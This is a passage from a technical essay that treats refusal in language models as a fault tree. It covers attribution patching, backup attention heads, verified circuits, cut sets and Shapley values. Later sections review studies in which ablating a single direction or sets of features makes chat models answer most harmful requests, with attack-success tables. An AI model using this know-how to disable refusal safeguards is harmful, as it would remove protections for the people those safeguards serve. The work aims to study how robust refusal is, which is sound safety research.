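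Birnbaum importance avoids this problem because its variable is a probability. A fault tree describes changes in how often $a$ is off. If $a$ is off in half of all runs and fully on in the rest, the average of $y$ is 0.74, midway between 0.98 and 0.50. The gradient instead describes changes in the strength of $a$, and if $a$ is at half strength in every run, $y$ is 0.88.

Using the log-odds of refusal, $\ln\frac{y}{1-y}$, as the score removes the error. The log-odds equal $4a + 4b - 4$, and removing $a$ lowers them by 4, as the gradient predicts. This is a good reason to take gradients of token scores instead of probabilities, although doing so cannot help with saturation deeper in the network.

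Perfect backups cause a different problem. If either component is enough,

$$y = 1 - (1-a)(1-b), \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial a} = 1 - b ,$$

which is zero when $b = 1$. The gradient is correct here, since removing $a$ alone changes nothing. It agrees with single ablation, and with Birnbaum importance at the working state, that neither component matters. Unlike a cumulative ablation search, gradient methods take every derivative while all the backups are still working, which is why Chen and colleagues found that they miss redundant connections altogether.

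### Repairs and their cost

Kramár and colleagues describe two ways attribution patching misses important components. One is saturation, especially in attention. A head converts raw scores for the earlier tokens into shares of attention that add up to one. If one token already has nearly all the attention, a small change in the scores has almost no effect, but fully replacing them could shift the attention entirely to other tokens.

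Gradient estimates can also be wrong because of cancellation. Suppose a component adds 1.00 to the output directly, and later components respond by subtracting 0.90, so its true effect is 0.10. If the gradient overstates the response by a tenth, the estimate is $1.00 - 0.99 = 0.01$, too small by a factor of ten. Self-repair produces this kind of opposing response, so estimates for heads with strong self-repair are probably at particular risk of this error.

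AtP\*, the improved method that Kramár and colleagues propose, addresses both saturation and cancellation. For saturation, it recalculates the attention shares exactly after each replacement and uses gradients only for the rest of the network. This takes less computation than two forward passes. For cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer to remove one of the opposing routes, and averages the sizes of the estimates. The computation required grows with the number of layers but not with the number of components. The second fix helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

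Integrated gradients deal with curvature more generally by averaging the gradient along the path from $a$ to $a'$:

$$\Delta = \delta\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla M(a + t\delta)\,dt .$$

This is exact, apart from the error from using a finite number of points. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) instead proposes correcting the usual estimate by adding the second-order term $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}H\delta$. The table shows each method's result for removing $a$ in the sigmoid example.

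| Method | Estimated drop | Cost in a large model |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.07 | two forward passes and one backward pass for all components together |
| Second-order correction | 0.21 | two backward passes for each component |
| Integrated gradients, five points | 0.48 | five backward passes for each component |
| Ablation | 0.48 | one forward pass for each component |

The methods in the two middle rows are hard to justify for a single component, because ablating it takes less compute and gives the true answer. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients, applied to one head at a time, would take about 25 days of GPU time per task in models with eight billion weights or more. Their correction is much faster and cut the error on one task in Llama-3.1-8B from 20% to 8%. They suggest applying it only to components that a reliability score flags as doubtful. But the score,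 as they define it, contains the same second-order term as the correction, so flagging a component already requires most of the computation that the correction needs.

Versions of integrated gradients that need less compute change all the components at once, for example by moving the model's input from one prompt to another in five steps. They don't give the exact effect of removing any one component, but in principle they can detect backups. If $a$ and $b$ fall together from 1 to 0 in the backup example, the derivative $1 - b$ rises from 0 to 1 and averages one half, so each component gets half the credit.

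Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, combine gradients with ablation-style tests. They measure a small sample of components exactly, take the median error of the gradient estimates in that sample, and shift the estimates for all unmeasured components by that amount. They use their remaining exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates. With 256 measurements per layer in Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, the average error was 17% to 26% lower than when they spent the same time measuring only the components with the largest estimates. Both approaches found the ten largest effects almost perfectly. Finding single points of failure mainly requires finding large effects, so the shift would help little.

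### Backups that no intact score can find

None of these repairs reliably finds dormant backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a perfect backup and an irrelevant component in the same model can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect. Any score calculated from those three quantities must rank the two components equally.

They then tested how well various scores pick out the eight backup name mover heads from 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small. Their measure is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing gives 0.5. Single ablation scored 0.60, attribution patching 0.65, a form of integrated gradients 0.58, and the cancellation repair from AtP\* 0.67. Integrated gradients therefore did worst of the four, despite its theoretical advantage.

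Taking the gradient after removing the three main name movers raised the result to 0.77, and comparing AtP\* estimates from before and after the removal raised it to 0.94. Researchers can evidently use gradients to find these backups, but only if they already know which heads to remove.

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports a similar problem in the same circuit. The methods it compares mostly agree on the key components and consistently rank one of the known backup heads very low. However, some methods rank one of the main name movers highly, while integrated gradients and direct interventions rank it near the bottom. Self-repair could explain its low rank under direct interventions, though the paper does not test this.

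### How well the rankings agree

The least favourable evidence comes from small image classifiers. In *Shannon observables*, Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025) trained ten networks to recognise handwritten digits, then switched off each neuron in three layers of five neurons and recorded the loss of accuracy. Within each layer, the Taylor score had a rank correlation of only 0.20 to 0.30 with the loss of accuracy. Across all 150 neurons, the correlation was −0.30 because the scores had different scales in different layers. The size of a neuron's weights and its average activity did no better overall.

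Their own measure is the share of a layer's information about the digit that a neuron adds once all the others are known. It correlated with the damage at 0.47, 0.61 and 0.83 in the three layers. But in a larger network, with up to 2,048 units in a layer, its layer averages were zero to within numerical error, so it could hardly have ranked the units. The digit networks were also a hard case for gradients, because their neurons could take only eight values and were mostly saturated.

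Gradient estimates are better in language models, at least near the top of the ranking. Zhang and Wang compared attribution patching with exact replacement in models with 124 million to nine billion weights. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) ranged from 0.35 to 0.72, so the two methods put roughly 68% to 86% of pairs of heads in the same order. For the five most important components, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects, depending on the model and task. The task with the correlation of 0.72 had an error of 52%, so attribution patching can rank heads well and still estimate the size of effects poorly.

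On the name task in GPT-2 small, attribution patching found 95% of the 20 most important heads. It missed a head that detects repeated words, which ranked 7th by exact replacement but 27th by gradient. The gradient estimate understated this head's effect by a factor of 4.4.

*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Llama-3.1-70B. The ordinary correlation between estimated and exact effects was 0.98, and the two top-20 lists overlapped by 95%, but the rank correlation over all heads was only 0.60. Most heads have little effect, so small errors in the estimates can easily change their order. This hardly matters for finding the few heads that could be single points of failure. The exact test was restoration, so the result may not carry over to ablation.

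*MIB*, a benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), instead tests whether the top-ranked connections can together reproduce the model's behaviour. They keep a share of the connections, replace the others with their values on a contrasting prompt, and measure how far the result is from the full model. The score is this distance averaged over many shares, with 0 being perfect.

| Ranking method | GPT-2 small, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice |
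|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact replacement, one connection at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Surprisingly, the gradient methods beat the exact one in Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They had to use fewer examples for the exact method because it is slow, and the effects of removing single connections may not predict the effect of removing many. Attribution patching also scores connections one at a time, so the smaller sample seems the more likely cause. An analyst with limited compute may therefore learn more from rough estimates on many prompts than from exact ones on a few.

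*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a follow-up competition in which entrants improved some of these scores by averaging several gradient methods. Another team dropped connections whose estimated effect changed sign across samples of the data. This worked well on most tasks, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 it scored 0.45, worse than the 0.14 for integrated gradients over inputs.

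Eswar and colleagues found that a ranking can be consistent across samples and still be poor. They ranked the rows of a model's weight matrices, each of which produces one number in a layer's output, and set the lowest-ranked 30% to zero, which should do little damage if the ranking is good. In Llama-3.1-8B, ranking by average activity gave almost the same order from 8 text samples as from 128 (rank correlation 0.994), but removing the lowest-ranked rows raised the model's perplexity to about 140,000. Ranking by integrated gradients was less consistent (0.965) but resulted in a perplexity of only 98.

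The same study is one of the few to apply gradients to refusal. Eswar and colleagues used them to find rows whose removal makes a model refuse more requests about hate and crime. Integrated gradients and a related backward-pass method chose largely different rows. Removing either set increased refusal, while removing random rows from the same layers did not, so two rankings can disagree and both be useful. But the experiment tested which removals are enough to add refusal, whereas finding single points of failure requires testing which removals destroy it.

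### Screening and confirmation

Attribution patching is best suited to screening. Ranking a component too high leads to one unnecessary ablation, but a component ranked too low may never be tested. Kramár and colleagues recommend replacing each component in a real run, starting with the largest estimates. They expect gradients to work better for heads and neurons than for whole layers, because replacing a layer is a bigger change. A model has few enough layers to test each one directly.

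For refusal, the screening score could be a smooth margin like the one Eswar and colleagues use, calculated separately for blatant and disguised requests. The confirmation step is then to ablate the leading candidates and calculate RAW from the resulting attack success rates. With errors as large as those Zhang and Wang report, a gradient-based RAW could be badly wrong even if the ranking is right.

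The components that never reach the confirmation stage also need checking. Kramár and colleagues set aside the 1,024 highest-ranked components and replace random subsets of the rest, including each component with probability $p$. For each component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that include it with that of the subsets that don't. This gives a statistical upper limit on the largest effect the screening missed.

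In reliability terms, the comparison estimates a component's Birnbaum importance when each of the others in the pool fails independently with probability $p$. Interactions between components, which Kramár and colleagues treat as a source of bias in this estimate, are useful information for a fault tree. If $p$ is 0.1, each member of a perfectly redundant pair has an importance of 0.1, while gradients and single ablation both give zero.

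## Sets of components that matter together

The only sure way to find a perfectly redundant pair is to ablate both members in the same run. Larger sets, such as the four neurons in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, also show up only when researchers ablate all the members together. Finding every minimal cut set up to a certain size therefore requires testing combinations of components, and the number of combinations grows very quickly with that size.

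### Counting the candidates

A model with $n$ components has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs and $n(n-1)(n-2)/6$ triples. The table gives these counts and the testing times for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small and for 10,000 features. The times assume 100 harmful requests per set and 1,000 requests a second.

| Size of set | Sets of heads | Time | Sets of features | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 144 | 14 seconds | 10,000 | 17 minutes |
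| Two | 10,296 | 17 minutes | 49,995,000 | 58 days |
| Three | 487,344 | 14 hours | 166,616,670,000 | about 530 years |

Ten thousand features form about 416 trillion sets of four. In a coherent system, the analyst can skip any set that contains a smaller known cut set, because the larger set cannot be minimal. But even 100 single points of failure among the features would eliminate only 3% of the triples.

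Finding one minimal cut set is far easier than finding them all. In a coherent system, an analyst can start with every component failed and repair them one at a time, undoing any repair that gets the system working again. The components still failed after every repair has been tried form a minimal cut set, and the search takes one test per component. For example, the system $T = A + B \cdot C$ fails when A fails or when B and C both fail. Repairing A first leads to the cut set $\{B, C\}$, while repairing B first leads to $\{A\}$. Which minimal cut set the search finds depends on the order of repairs, and there may be a smaller one.

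This shortcut doesn't apply directly to refusal. Giving usable help with a crime requires most of the model to work, and a model with every component ablated produces only gibberish. The search for cut sets therefore has to begin from a smaller set of components whose ablation is already known to make the model give usable help.

### Blocking sets and circuits

Hadad, Katz and Bassan approach the problem through path sets in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. They keep a circuit $C$ running, replace the activations of all other components, and apply a test $\Phi(C)$ of whether the circuit is still faithful to the full model. The test might require the circuit's score for the correct answer to stay within a tolerance $\delta$ of the full model's score. It is monotone if adding components never breaks faithfulness:

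$$\Phi(C) \ \text{ and } \ C \subseteq C' \ \Longrightarrow\ \Phi(C').$$

If the test is monotone, the analyst can identify blocking sets by checking only the full model, because a set whose removal breaks the full model must also break every smaller circuit. The terms then match those of a fault tree:

| Circuits | Fault trees |
|---|---|
| Loss of faithfulness | Top event |
| Monotone test | Coherent system |
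| Faithful circuit | Path set |
| Faithful circuit with no smaller faithful circuit inside it | Minimal path set |
| Blocking set | Cut set |

A circuit is unfaithful if its score moves too far in either direction, so using unfaithfulness as the top event would count an ablation that made refusal firmer as a failure. For refusal, the analyst would need a test that limits only how far the score can fall.

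Hadad and colleagues give a small example of what goes wrong without monotonicity. Three units each output the input $x$, which lies between 0 and 1, and the network computes

$$y = u - v + w = x .$$

Setting $u$ or $w$ to zero changes the output from $x$ to 0, and setting $v$ to zero changes it to $2x$, so all three look like single points of failure under single ablation. But if $u$ and $v$ are both zero, the output is $x$ again, so $w$ is enough by itself. A search that removes one unit at a time stops immediately and reports the whole network as the smallest circuit it can find.

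### Why either list gives the other

A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each set. If the test is monotone, the faithful circuits are exactly the hitting sets for the collection of blocking sets.

Suppose a circuit contains at least one component from every blocking set but is not faithful. Removing all the components outside the circuit then breaks the model, so those components form a blocking set. The circuit contains none of them, which contradicts the assumption.

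Every faithful circuit shares at least one component with every blocking set. If a faithful circuit shared none with some blocking set, removing that set would leave the whole circuit in place. By monotonicity, the remaining components would then be faithful, so the set would not be blocking.

The smallest faithful circuit is therefore the smallest hitting set of the blocking sets. Gainer-Dewar and Vera-Licona (2016), in *The minimal hitting set generation problem*, describe a more general result. If no set in a collection contains another, finding the collection's minimal hitting sets, and then the minimal hitting sets of those, gives back the original collection. In the three-part system, the minimal cut sets $\{A\}$ and $\{B, C\}$ have the minimal hitting sets $\{A, B\}$ and $\{A, C\}$, which are the minimal path sets. The minimal hitting sets of these path sets are $\{A\}$ and $\{B, C\}$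 again. A complete list of either kind therefore determines the other.

Every faithful circuit must include at least one component from each blocking set. Hadad and colleagues use this in a search that tests sets of one component, then two, and so on, skipping any that contain a known blocking set. After each size, a solver computes the smallest set that includes at least one component from every blocking set found so far. If this set passes the faithfulness test, it is the smallest possible faithful circuit. If not, its size is still a lower limit on the size of any faithful circuit.

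In the pumping system, where A is the valve, the first round finds only one blocking set, $\{A\}$. The smallest hitting set is then the valve alone, which supplies no water without a pump. The second round tests the only remaining pair, $\{B, C\}$, which is also a blocking set. The smallest hitting set is now the valve with either pump, which does supply water. The search has removed four sets of components instead of all seven.

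### Making the test monotone

Ordinary tests of faithfulness may not be monotone, meaning that restoring a component to a circuit that passes can make it fail, so Hadad and colleagues use a stricter test. A circuit passes only if it stays within $\delta$ of the full model for every input in a region, even when the other components are set to any values that some input in an equally large or larger region could produce. Restoring a component should then do no harm, because the test already covers its normal value as one of the possible replacements.

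The proof also requires that any mix of activations taken from different inputs could arise from a single input. No network whose later layers respond to its earlier ones can satisfy this exactly, because the activations of one layer determine those of the next. One way to avoid this requirement would be to let each component's replacement vary independently over a fixed range that covers everything the component might compute. The test would then be monotone but harder to pass. In the three-unit network, $w$ would no longer be enough, since different replacements for $u$ and $v$ would not cancel.

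### Experiments on small vision networks

Hadad and colleagues tested four networks with 8 to 72 components. The components were neurons in a network that reads handwritten digits, and filters (small pattern detectors) in the other three. The researchers first built circuits by removing components one at a time, and checked faithfulness in two ways. One check used a few sample images, and the other used a verifier, a program that proves a bound for every image in a small region around the samples.

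| Network | Components | Circuit size from samples | Share that held across the region | Circuit size with the verifier | Time with the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Everyday objects | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

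Searches based on samples took less than a second, but most of the circuits they found stopped being faithful for at least one image in a region of nearly identical images. The verified circuits stayed faithful throughout that region, as verification requires, and were only slightly larger. However, when the region was made five times as wide for the digit network, the average verified circuit grew from 15.8 neurons to 28.8, nearly the entire network.

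The faithfulness of circuits also varied with the replacement values. Depending on the network, 38% to 58% of circuits found with zero ablation stayed faithful under every allowed replacement, as did 33% to 63% of those found with mean ablation. A path set for refusal found with one type of ablation on a few prompts probably has similar exceptions.

The search for blocking sets used only the digit network. It tested sets of up to three neurons, at most 4,991 per image, on each of 50 images separately. The smallest hitting set was never larger than the circuit found by removing neurons one at a time, as the theory predicts for a monotone test. In some runs the two were the same size, so removing neurons one at a time had found a smallest possible circuit. Some of the hitting sets also passed the faithfulness test.

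### How hard the search is in general

The amount of computation depends on how strong a guarantee the analyst wants. The table gives the number of faithfulness tests for 10,000 components.

| Guarantee | Tests |
|---|---|
| At least one component of the circuit is essential | about 14 |
| Every component is essential, taken one at a time | up to 50 million |
| No group of components is removable, given a monotone test | 10,000 |

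The method with 14 tests comes from Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, whose work Hadad and colleagues extend. It puts the components in a fixed order and removes the first half. If the remaining circuit is still faithful, it removes more components, and otherwise it removes fewer. Each test halves the range left to search. The search ends at a component whose removal breaks the circuit after all the earlier ones are removed. This proves that the component matters when the earlier ones are removed and the later ones are kept, but the circuit may still contain thousands of unnecessary components.

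Finding the smallest circuit is much harder. The smallest hitting set problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly, although modern solvers often succeed in practice. Gainer-Dewar and Vera-Licona say the exact difficulty of listing all minimal hitting sets is unknown. Each faithfulness test can also be hard, because proving properties of even simple networks is NP-hard. Hadad and colleagues limited the verifier's search to 45 seconds per question. They cite Adolfi and colleagues among those who found that explanations with guarantees are often intractable to compute.

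Verifiers still work poorly on transformers, so an analyst of a language model would have to use ablations on sample prompts instead of proofs. Testing every set of up to three heads in GPT-2 small is feasible, as the first table shows, but the results would hold only for the prompts tested. For features, the analyst needs some way to guess which sets are worth testing.

### Interactions between two components

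Joint reliability importance measures how much the effect of losing one component depends on the state of another. Let $R_{11}$ be the risk when both have failed, $R_{10}$ and $R_{01}$ the risks when only one has, and $R_{00}$ the risk when both work. Then

$$J = R_{11} - R_{10} - R_{01} + R_{00} .$$

Borgonovo's *The Reliability Importance of Components and Prime Implicants* credits the measure to Hong and Lie (1993) and Armstrong (1995). The measure equals the second derivative of the risk with respect to the two failure probabilities, so it is how much one component's Birnbaum importance rises when the other fails.

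For a pair of backups, the top event occurs only if both are lost, so $J = 1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$. For complements, two components that are both needed, losing either one is enough, so $J = 1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$. Many papers calculate $J$ from the probability that the system works rather than fails, which reverses both signs.

In the three-part system, B and C have a joint importance of $1 - X_A = 0.999$, while A and B have a joint importance of $-X_C = -0.1$. Borgonovo shows that under the rare-event approximation, a minimal cut set always has a joint importance of 1, and components that share no cut set have a joint importance of 0. The approximation is therefore off by 0.1 for A and B, because C fails in a tenth of all demands.

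Four attack success rates are enough to estimate $J$ for two components of a language model. Suppose a model answers 2% of harmful requests when intact, 3% when either of two heads is removed alone, and 60% when both are removed. Then $J = 0.60 - 0.03 - 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.56$, and the heads are almost perfect backups for each other.

A positive $J$ does not prove that there is a backup, however. In the earlier example, a head has either a spare or a brake. Using falls in the score instead of risks, $J = 1.0 - 0.3 - 0 = 0.7$ for the spare and $J = 0.3 - 0.3 + 0.7 = 0.7$ for the brake. The analyst has to look at the single ablations to tell the two cases apart.

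Gong and colleagues compared gradient estimates from before and after removing the main name movers, which in effect estimated the interaction between each remaining head and that group.

### Sharing the credit

Interactions can involve more than two components. For the three-part system, the risk is

$$R = X_A + X_B X_C - X_A X_B X_C ,$$

and the coefficients are the importances at the working state: 1 for A, 1 for the pair B and C, −1 for all three together, and 0 for everything else. Borgonovo proves that such an expansion is exact for any system, coherent or not. The interaction terms hardly matter when failure probabilities change slightly. In one of Borgonovo's examples, which has three parts that must all fail, interactions between pairs start to show when each probability rises by 0.001, and the three-way interaction becomes relevant above 0.1. Ablation raises the probability from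 0 to 1, so every term counts in full.

To give each component a single score, the analyst has to divide these terms. The Shapley value, which game theorists developed to share out the winnings of a coalition, splits each term equally among the components in it:

$$\text{A: } 1 - \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{2}{3}, \qquad \text{B and C: } \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{1}{6} \text{ each}.$$

The three values add up to 1, the total change in risk when everything fails.

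Reliability engineers reached the same numbers with a different method. In 1975 Barlow and Proschan defined a component's importance as the probability that its failure is the one that brings the system down. If all components have the same distribution of lifetimes, every order of failure is equally likely. A, B and C can fail in six orders. A's failure brings the system down unless B and C have both failed already, so it does so in four of the six. B's failure brings it down only in the order C, B, A, and C's only in the order B, C, A. The shares are again 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

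Szajowski and Średnicka (2021), in *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components*, give formulas that connect these values to Birnbaum importance. Suppose every component has the same failure probability $x$, and write $a_i(x)$ for the Birnbaum importance of component $i$. Then

$$\text{Shapley value} = \int_0^1 a_i(x)\,dx, \qquad \text{Banzhaf value} = a_i\!\left(\tfrac12\right).$$

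For A, $a_A(x) = 1 - x^2$, which averages 2/3 and equals 0.75 at one half. For B, $a_B(x) = x(1-x)$, which averages 1/6 and equals 0.25 at one half. The Banzhaf values are the structural importances calculated earlier, and they don't add up to 1. (One sentence in Szajowski and Średnicka's paper matches the engineering measures to the game theorists' the other way round, but their formulas settle the question.)

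Both values give credit to backups that single ablation misses. This makes them attractive for language models, but it also makes them a poor test for single points of failure. Compare the three-part system with one in which A alone is enough to keep things working:

| | $T = A + B \cdot C$ | $T = A \cdot (B + C)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal cut sets | {A} and {B, C} | {A, B} and {A, C} |
| Effect of losing A alone | top event | none |
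| Shapley values of A, B, C | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| Banzhaf values of A, B, C | 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 |

The system on the right has no single point of failure, yet its scores are the same as the other system's. This always happens when the path sets of one system are the cut sets of the other. A high Shapley value can therefore mean either that the system fails without the component or that the component can keep the system working by itself. Ablating only that component is enough to distinguish the two cases.

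The size of a Shapley value is also hard to compare across models, because the values always add up to 1. If refusal failed whenever any one of 100 components was lost, each would be a single point of failure with a Shapley value of just 0.01.

Computing a Shapley value exactly requires the risk for every subset of components, which is infeasible for more than a few dozen components, but random subsets give an estimate. The check by Kramár and colleagues, which replaces each component with probability $p$, estimates Birnbaum importance at $x = p$. With $p = 0.5$ it would estimate the Banzhaf value, and with a new $p$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 for each subset it would estimate the Shapley value. However, a language model with half its components missing is unlikely to produce readable text, let alone a refusal. A small $p$ seems more sensible because it detects small sets of backups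 while the model still works.

### Dormant features in refusal

In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) looked for sets of features that refusal depends on jointly. They tested two open chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 861 harmful requests, and a separate classifier judged whether each response was harmful. For each request, they started from a large set of features related to refusal and discarded groups that had little influence on it. Across all requests, this left 110 different features for Llama and 2,538 for Gemma.

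The researchers then noticed that 77 of the 110 features in Llama, and 1,656 of the 2,538 in Gemma, were inactive on prompts for which the search had selected them. Ablating an inactive feature should change nothing. But when they ablated only the active features, the models refused many more requests than when they ablated the full set.

| Features ablated | Gemma, share of requests answered | Llama, share of requests answered |
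|---|---|---|
| All selected features | 33% | 70% |
| Only those active in the intact model | 12% | 43% |
| Active ones plus those from the interaction search | 31% | 57% |
| The same number of random active features | 0.6% | 0% |

Without ablation, the models seem to have answered 4 and 71 of the 861 requests. The paper lists these numbers as rates, but they make sense only as counts.

Prakash and colleagues conclude that ablating the active features causes dormant ones to switch on and partly restore refusal, as backup heads do for names. In a follow-up test on Llama, 74% of the dormant features became active after the active ones were ablated, which supports this conclusion. In a fault tree, the dormant features would belong in the same cut sets as the active ones, although they would score as irrelevant on every measure taken from the intact model.

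About 97% of the dormant Llama features that became active did so at the marker that opens the text, before the user's request. Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so nothing at that position can depend on what the user asked. The features may therefore be reacting to the ablation itself rather than taking over the detection of harm. They can still affect refusal, because later tokens use information from that position. When the researchers strengthened the corresponding features in Gemma, its responses called meditation harmful or refused to discuss it, while Llama's responses only contained stray uses of the word "no".

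To look for further features, Prakash and colleagues used a factorization machine, a model that predicts an outcome from individual inputs and from pairs of them. They trained it on the feature activations $x_i$ from harmful and harmless requests:

$$\hat{y} = w_0 + \sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} (v_i \cdot v_j)\, x_i x_j .$$

Each feature has a weight $w_i$ and a short vector $v_i$, and the dot product of two features' vectors gives the strength of their interaction. With 10,000 features, estimating every pair separately would require about 50 million numbers, while vectors of ten numbers require only 100,000. The researchers then selected features whose vectors resembled those of the features they had already found.

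The interaction term describes which features occur together in the intact model, not what happens when both are removed, although it resembles joint importance in being the second derivative of the prediction with respect to two activations. The dormant features came from the earlier ablation search. A factorization machine trained on intact activations could not have found any that were inactive on every training prompt, because $x_i = 0$ throughout for such a feature and the training data therefore contain no information about its interactions.

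Prakash and colleagues cite a comparison with a linear classifier as evidence that the interactions matter. Ablating the Llama features with the largest linear weights made the model answer only 101 requests. Ablating only the features that the factorization machine had added made it answer 330 of the 372 that it had answered without its active features. However, the factorization machine search started from features already known to affect refusal and the linear search did not, which could explain part of the gap.

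The two groups of features were not independent either. In Llama, ablating the added features switched off 12% of the original active ones and weakened the rest by 81% on average. The added group may therefore have broken refusal partly by disabling the original group, in which case the two groups are not alternative supports for refusal. In Gemma, ablating the added features had almost no effect on the original ones and made the model answer only 8 requests, but ablating the original ones switched off all the added ones.

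A set of features is a cut set for a given request if ablating it ends refusal, but Prakash and colleagues did not show that their cut sets were minimal. They kept or discarded features in groups, so a group kept for one important feature could include several unnecessary ones. The paper also cites an estimate that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random seeds share only about 30% of their features, so repeating the search with another autoencoder could give quite different cut sets for the same model.

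## Directions spread over many neurons, and failures with a common cause

A fault tree starts from a parts list. Engineers who inspect the same plant will list the same pumps, because they don't choose where one pump ends and the next begins. But analysts can divide a language model into parts in quite different ways and still produce complete lists, so a behaviour may have a single point of failure on one list and none on another.

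### More features than dimensions

Superposition, the packing of more features into a network than it has dimensions, can work because most features are absent most of the time. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies a network that stores 16 features in a state of only four numbers. Each feature $i$ has its own direction $e_i$, and the state is the sum

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{16} x_i\, e_i ,$$

where $x_i$ is the feature's strength, or zero if the feature is absent. Each feature appears in a tenth of the inputs, independently of the others. An average input therefore contains 1.6 features, and fewer than 2% of inputs contain more than four, which gives a decoder some chance of recovering the strengths.

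The overlap makes ablation less selective than switching off a pump. If two features have unit directions with a dot product of 0.2, removing one direction also reduces the other feature's strength by 4%. Removing a direction with hundreds of such neighbours slightly weakens them all.

A feature that involves many neurons is not necessarily redundant. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) trained small networks with dropout, which switches off random neurons, and found that the number of features they represented fell by up to half. The paper's explanation is that dropout makes the network store each feature redundantly across several neurons, which leaves room for fewer features. Superposition also spreads features across neurons, but it makes room for more of them, so the spread alone does not show that the network could lose any of those neurons without harm.

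Finding a direction does not show that the network uses it. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tested whether features recovered by sparse autoencoders had a causal effect. Up to 77% had none in a poor autoencoder, and 9% had none in an excellent one, even though some of these matched the true direction almost perfectly. An analyst therefore has to ablate a direction to test its effect before adding it to a fault tree.

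### Two neurons and one direction

Suppose two neurons have activations $n_1$ and $n_2$, and a model refuses whenever $n_1 + n_2$ is above 0.5. A harmful request sets both to 1. Ablating just one neuron leaves a sum of 1, so the model still refuses. The only minimal cut set is the pair, so neither neuron is a single point of failure.

The same two numbers can also be written as coordinates along two perpendicular directions, $r = (1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $s = (1,-1)/\sqrt2$. Ablating a direction means subtracting the part of the state that lies along it:

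$$x' = x - (x\cdot r)\,r .$$

| Ablated | State left | Sum | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | (0, 1) | 1 | refuses |
| Neuron 2 | (1, 0) | 1 | refuses |
| Direction $r$ | (0, 0) | 0 | answers |
| Direction $s$ | (1, 1) | 2 | refuses |

On the second parts list, $r$ is a single point of failure and $s$ is irrelevant. The model is the same in both cases.

Ablating $r$ removes less information than ablating both neurons. Suppose later layers use the difference $n_1 - n_2$ to determine whether the request is in French, and a harmful French request gives the state (1.3, 0.7). Switching off both neurons also destroys that information. Ablating $r$ leaves (0.3, −0.3), so the sum is 0 and the model answers, but the difference is still 0.6. In a real model, a direction can involve thousands of neurons. Switching all of them off would leave nothing that works, while removing the direction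 may leave most other abilities intact.

The critical direction isn't unique either. Ablating a direction at an angle $\theta$ from the first neuron's axis leaves a sum of $1 - \sin 2\theta$, which is below 0.5 for every angle between 15° and 75°. Each of the infinitely many directions in this range is a single point of failure, and none of them is a neuron. If the model instead needed a sum above 1.5 to refuse, the range would widen to between −15° and 105° and would include both neurons, which are perpendicular. In both cases the model only compares a sum with a threshold, so the number of critical directions is not a measure of the number of mechanisms.

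A model also has far more possible directions than neurons, so finding a critical direction is less surprising than finding a critical neuron. The finding means more if the same direction is critical for many different requests and removing it leaves other behaviour unchanged.

### One direction in thirteen models

Refusal comes close to meeting both conditions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a single direction that mediates refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. Removing the direction stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The effect on other abilities was small.

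In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong repeated the ablation on four models with 200 harmful requests. A separate model judged whether each response was harmful, so a response did not count as harmful just because it lacked a stock phrase. The rates of harmful responses are enough to calculate Birnbaum importance and RAW at the working state.

| Model | Harmful answers, intact | Harmful answers, direction removed | Birnbaum importance | RAW |
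|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 1.0% | 66.5% | 0.66 | 67 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 2.5% | 92.0% | 0.90 | 37 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 2.0% | 91.0% | 0.89 | 46 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 1.5% | 60.0% | 0.59 | 40 |

RAW is highest for Llama 2 and lowest for Llama 3, while Birnbaum importance is highest for Llama 3. Each intact model's rate is based on only two to five harmful answers, so one more from the intact Llama 2 would cut its RAW from 67 to 44. Its Birnbaum importance would hardly change, so that seems the better number to report here.

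The direction is very important by either measure, but it is not a perfect single point of failure. Without it, Gemma 2 9B still gave no harmful answer to 40% of the requests. Some of those responses may have been vague or damaged rather than refusals, since the judge checked only for harmful content.

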